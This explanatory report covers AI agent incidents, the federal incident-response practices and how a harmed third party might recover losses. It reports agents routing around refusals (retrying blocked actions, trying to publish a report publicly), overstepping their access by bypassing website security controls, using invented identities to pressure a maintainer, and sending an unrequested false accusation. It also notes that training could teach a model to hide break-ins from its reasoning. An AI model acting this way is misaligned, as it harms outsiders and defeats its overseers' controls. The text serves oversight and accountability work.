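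Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real sessions also favours automatic refusals. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harms Anthropic gives as examples, such as deleting a production database or leaking source code, would fall mainly on the user's own company rather than on third parties.

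Agents do not always accept a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that they look for alternative routes by design. Anthropic replayed parts of its models' break-ins with auto mode denying actions. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, though it went on gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. There were too few replays to show how often it would eventually have got through.

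A refusal has to cover the result the agent is trying to achieve as well as the particular command. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the publication and asked the user what to do next. If auto mode had blocked only that site, Claude could have tried another.

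## Notifying, repairing and paying for harm

When the safeguards fail and an agent harms a third party, whoever runs the agent has to limit the damage, tell the people affected and repair as much as possible. Some losses usually remain, and somebody has to bear them.

In a hypothetical case, a housing company uses an agent to arrange repairs. A fire alarm fails, and the agent matches an old invoice from "M. Lund" to Maria Lund, an electrician who has never worked in the building. It emails the local register of electricians to say that she left the wiring dangerous. The register suspends her for three weeks while it investigates, and she loses $9,000 of work. Nobody at the company told the agent to report anyone, and nobody read the email before it went out.

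### After somebody notices

Once the company learns of the mistake, it has six jobs:

1. *Contain the agent.* Stop it, cancel its email login, and pause any other agents that run on the same instructions.
2. *Keep the evidence.* Save the agent's notes, instructions and logs before anyone reinstalls anything.
3. *Find who was affected.* Search for other reports the agent sent, and for other people it confused.
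4. *Tell them.* Lund may know only that someone complained about her.
5. *Undo what can be undone.* Withdraw the report, and ask the register to correct anything it passed on.
6. *Decide whether to restart.* Run the same case again with the fix in place, and check that the agent no longer sends the email.

These jobs can conflict. Wiping a machine contains an agent quickly but destroys the evidence. Finding everyone affected before sending any notices makes the notices accurate, but Lund loses another day's work for each day the company spends searching.

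OpenAI began notifying outside organisations before it had a complete list of those affected. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that on 25 September 2026 the company said it was sending notices on a rolling basis wherever its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise affected a website. It had notified dozens by then, and later put the number at more than 100 organisations as of 26 September, with more notices expected. Some of these warnings may turn out to be false alarms, but an organisation that is warned early can change its passwords and save its logs before they expire.

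Repairing harm often requires the third party's help. Some of OpenAI's agents altered other people's websites, which later needed cleaning up. A developer that sent another agent to clean them up without permission would be intruding again. TechRadar points out that, in its official guidance, the US government asks AI companies to revoke only the credentials they control. If an agent has used an outside company's password, that company has to change it, so someone has to notify the company.

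In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Repairing this harm would require deleting the false accounts and telling the maintainer which correspondents were invented and whether any of their code got into the software.

### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this sort. They were the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table draws on summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.)

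| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and procedures ready | Hold drills and open a channel for incoming reports |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
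| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Save the model, and even the actions that the controls rejected |
| Respond | 6. Stop the unwanted activity | Shut down the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Notify those whose systems the agent exploited on its way to another target |
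| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Practice 7 includes a precaution specific to AI. When an incident happens during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect next time. For example, penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a break-in might only teach it to leave break-ins out of its reasoning.

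The practices focus on the *control incident*, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping humans in charge. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near misses deserve attention because a collection of them can show what repeatedly comes close to failing.

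Harm to outsiders is neither necessary nor sufficient for an event to count as a control incident. Pricing programs that keep prices high, for example, harm outsiders without breaching any limit their sellers set. The email about Lund is less clear, because the housing company never banned such reports, but accusing a stranger probably goes beyond the implicit limits of arranging repairs.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, and they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for engineers, because hijacked and uninstructed actions need different fixes, and a hijacking may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But Lund would still have lost three weeks' work if a hidden prompt had produced the email.

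### What outsiders get from the guidance

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. That focus is reasonable given where the summer's worst incidents happened. But TechRadar's contributor objects that none of the organisations he lists as victims was training or testing an agent when an agent affected it. He wants advice for them too, such as how to keep their own logs out of an agent's reach and how to make it easy for an AI company to contact them.

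His objection could go further, since his advice is for companies with security teams. Under practice 8, as National Law Review summarises it, an organisation should notify parties whose *systems* an agent compromised or exploited. The register's inbox worked normally, and Lund had no system involved. A company could therefore follow the wording without notifying the person it had harmed most.

Contracts leave the same gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Such terms would help the housing company learn of a fault in its agent, but Lund has no contract with the company or its vendor.

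NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, and MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines. Participants in the workshop also noted that keeping evidence can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in it. For example, a third party whose medical file an agent has read may want every copy deleted, while investigators need one to prove what happened.

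### What the White House demands

In September, the administration's draft framework for AI had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models caused before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration's position hardened after Anthropic disclosed on 9 October the false police tip and the visa applications. In a statement quoted by AFP, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, and that this process "is not optional".

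*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The federal practices that followed a week later were voluntary. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill still have a strong reason to comply, but such a demand gives an injured outsider nothing to rely on in court.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the force's leaders, will build a system through which AI companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

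Several later steps bear on enforcement:

- On 4 November, Michael said the task force would publish the laws that already apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.
- On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement on AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a focus on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, which would leave accidents low on the list.
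- AI companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee to oversee this work should meet by 31 January 2027, reports iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

A Senate bill would also require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a deadline, counted from the day Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, would have shortened the 81 days by only six.

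### How Lund might recover her losses

A notice and an apology would not replace Lund's $9,000. To get it back, she would probably have to sue, and the law varies from country to country. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by attorneys at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, who expect American courts to extend existing kinds of legal claim to cover agents. Three of these claims could apply to Lund's case.

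To prove negligence, Lund would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her loss. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. An owner who skips a precaution that costs less than this expected loss is careless. (The rule for when an agent should ask has the same form.) If 1 in 500 of the agent's reports named the wrong person, at an average cost to that person of $9,000, the expected loss would be $18 a report. Having an employee check the name might cost $2, so the company should have done it.

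If the company has to pay for the harm its mistakes cause, the check becomes worth the money. Economists recommend charging companies for externalities for the same reason, and here a court sets the charge after the harm has occurred.

Lund might still lose a negligence claim, because courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to compensate financial losses that don't result from physical injury or property damage. She might do better with defamation, which covers false statements that injure a person's reputation. But many courts protect people who report a suspected danger to the authorities in good faith, even if they are wrong, and it's unclear what good faith means when no human read the report.

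**Product liability.** Lund would sue the developer or the vendor, arguing that the agent had a defective design, lacked adequate safeguards or came without proper warnings. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has already used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A replay could help her if it shows that the agent often accuses people based on a surname, whatever its instructions, because the fault would then look like the developer's. If the agent does so only under this company's instructions, the developer has a good defense.

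The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for the claimant to prove.

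But the directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work; and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A pedestrian injured by a defective driverless car has a claim. Lund's lost income and damaged reputation would not qualify by themselves, although they might if she became clinically depressed as a result. Only individuals can claim, so a university whose server an agent exploited could not. National law may still offer other routes to compensation.

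Under agency law, a company is generally responsible for what its human agents do with its authority. This may be *actual* authority, which the company gave expressly or by implication, or *apparent* authority, where the company's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent may act for it. The register could reasonably assume that an email from the company's repairs address was official. Apparent authority therefore helps the register more than it helps Lund, who never dealt with the agent or relied on anything it wrote.

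The rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work suits her better. A repairs clerk who carelessly reported the wrong electrician would still have been doing the job, though badly, and the company would usually be liable for anything the clerk was liable for. But software cannot be sued. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether whoever deployed the agent authorised its conduct. If a court reads the instructions narrowly, the company could escape liability for something an agent did, even though it would have been liable if a clerk had done the same thing, which seems hard to justify.

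Whichever claim Lund chose, she would need evidence of what the company and the developer knew. Hoefer notes that candid incident reports would be valuable to a plaintiff as evidence, which gives companies a motive to write less candid ones. National Law Review advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This advice is ordinary, but it could keep the best account of the mistake from a plaintiff who needs it. The same article says the ten federal practices are likely to become a benchmark for reasonable care. They would carry more weight against a developer than against a housing company, given the audience the agencies wrote them for.

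### What courts have decided

The closest decided case to Lund's is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had suffered no recoverable loss. Lund's position is stronger on the facts, since the register received no warning and acted on the report, which cost her a definite sum. Lund could sue a company whose agent sent an accusation unprompted, whereas Walters sued the developer of a chatbot that had answered a question.

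In 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger a little over C$800 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt was a customer, though, so the case does not settle what a company owes to people who are not its customers.

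Two American cases involve outsiders more directly, but PYMNTS describes only interim rulings. A court allowed job applicants' discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. If that theory succeeds, a vendor could be directly liable to people who never chose its product. In March 2026, another court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from entering users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. That case is now before an appeals court. The reasoning would help a website owner keep agents out, but it would not help somebody like Lund.

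Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still dispute what caused the loss, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### When nobody foresaw the loss

Suppose the mistake occurs in only 1 of every 10,000 reports, much less often than in the earlier calculation, and neither the company nor the developer had any reason to expect it. Lund would then have little chance of winning a negligence claim, because neither of them was careless. She bears the loss unless the law makes one of them pay even without fault.

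The case for making the operator pay is that it chose to use the agent, benefits from its work, and decides what it may do without approval. The company could have stopped the agent from emailing outside bodies even if it hadn't foreseen this particular mistake. Lund can also easily identify the company, because its name was on the email, but may never learn which model the agent used.

The developer can change the learned policy, and it sees far more cases than any one operator. A developer whose customers send a million reports a year would face about 100 mistakes, costing $900,000, and would have a strong reason to look for the cause. It could cover that cost by charging 90 cents more per report.

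Developers can fairly reply that they don't control how people use their products. A flat charge makes careful operators subsidise careless ones, and a developer that gives its software away has no price to raise to cover the charge. Heavy liability might also lead developers to forbid useful work that carries a small risk. If a loss was unforeseeable, liability could not have prevented it.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because what a company foresees depends on how hard it looks for risks. If a developer pays only for the risks it knew about, it has a reason not to look for others. Making it pay for every mistake gives it a reason to find those risks before they cause harm. Even where nothing could have prevented the loss, the company and the developer can insure against it or spread it over many customers, which Lund can't easily do.

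A sensible arrangement would let the injured person claim from the operator, and let the operator recover its payment from the developer if replays trace the mistake to the model. The operator and developer can agree to split the cost differently in their contract, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. They shouldn't bind an injured person who never saw the contract either.

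This arrangement works worst when the operator is a hobbyist with no money or is anonymous, like the person behind MJ Rathbun, because a claim against them may be worth nothing. Many countries handle a similar problem on the roads by requiring drivers to carry insurance and running a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. An insurance requirement is easier to enforce for cars than for agents, because police can stop a car and check its number plate.
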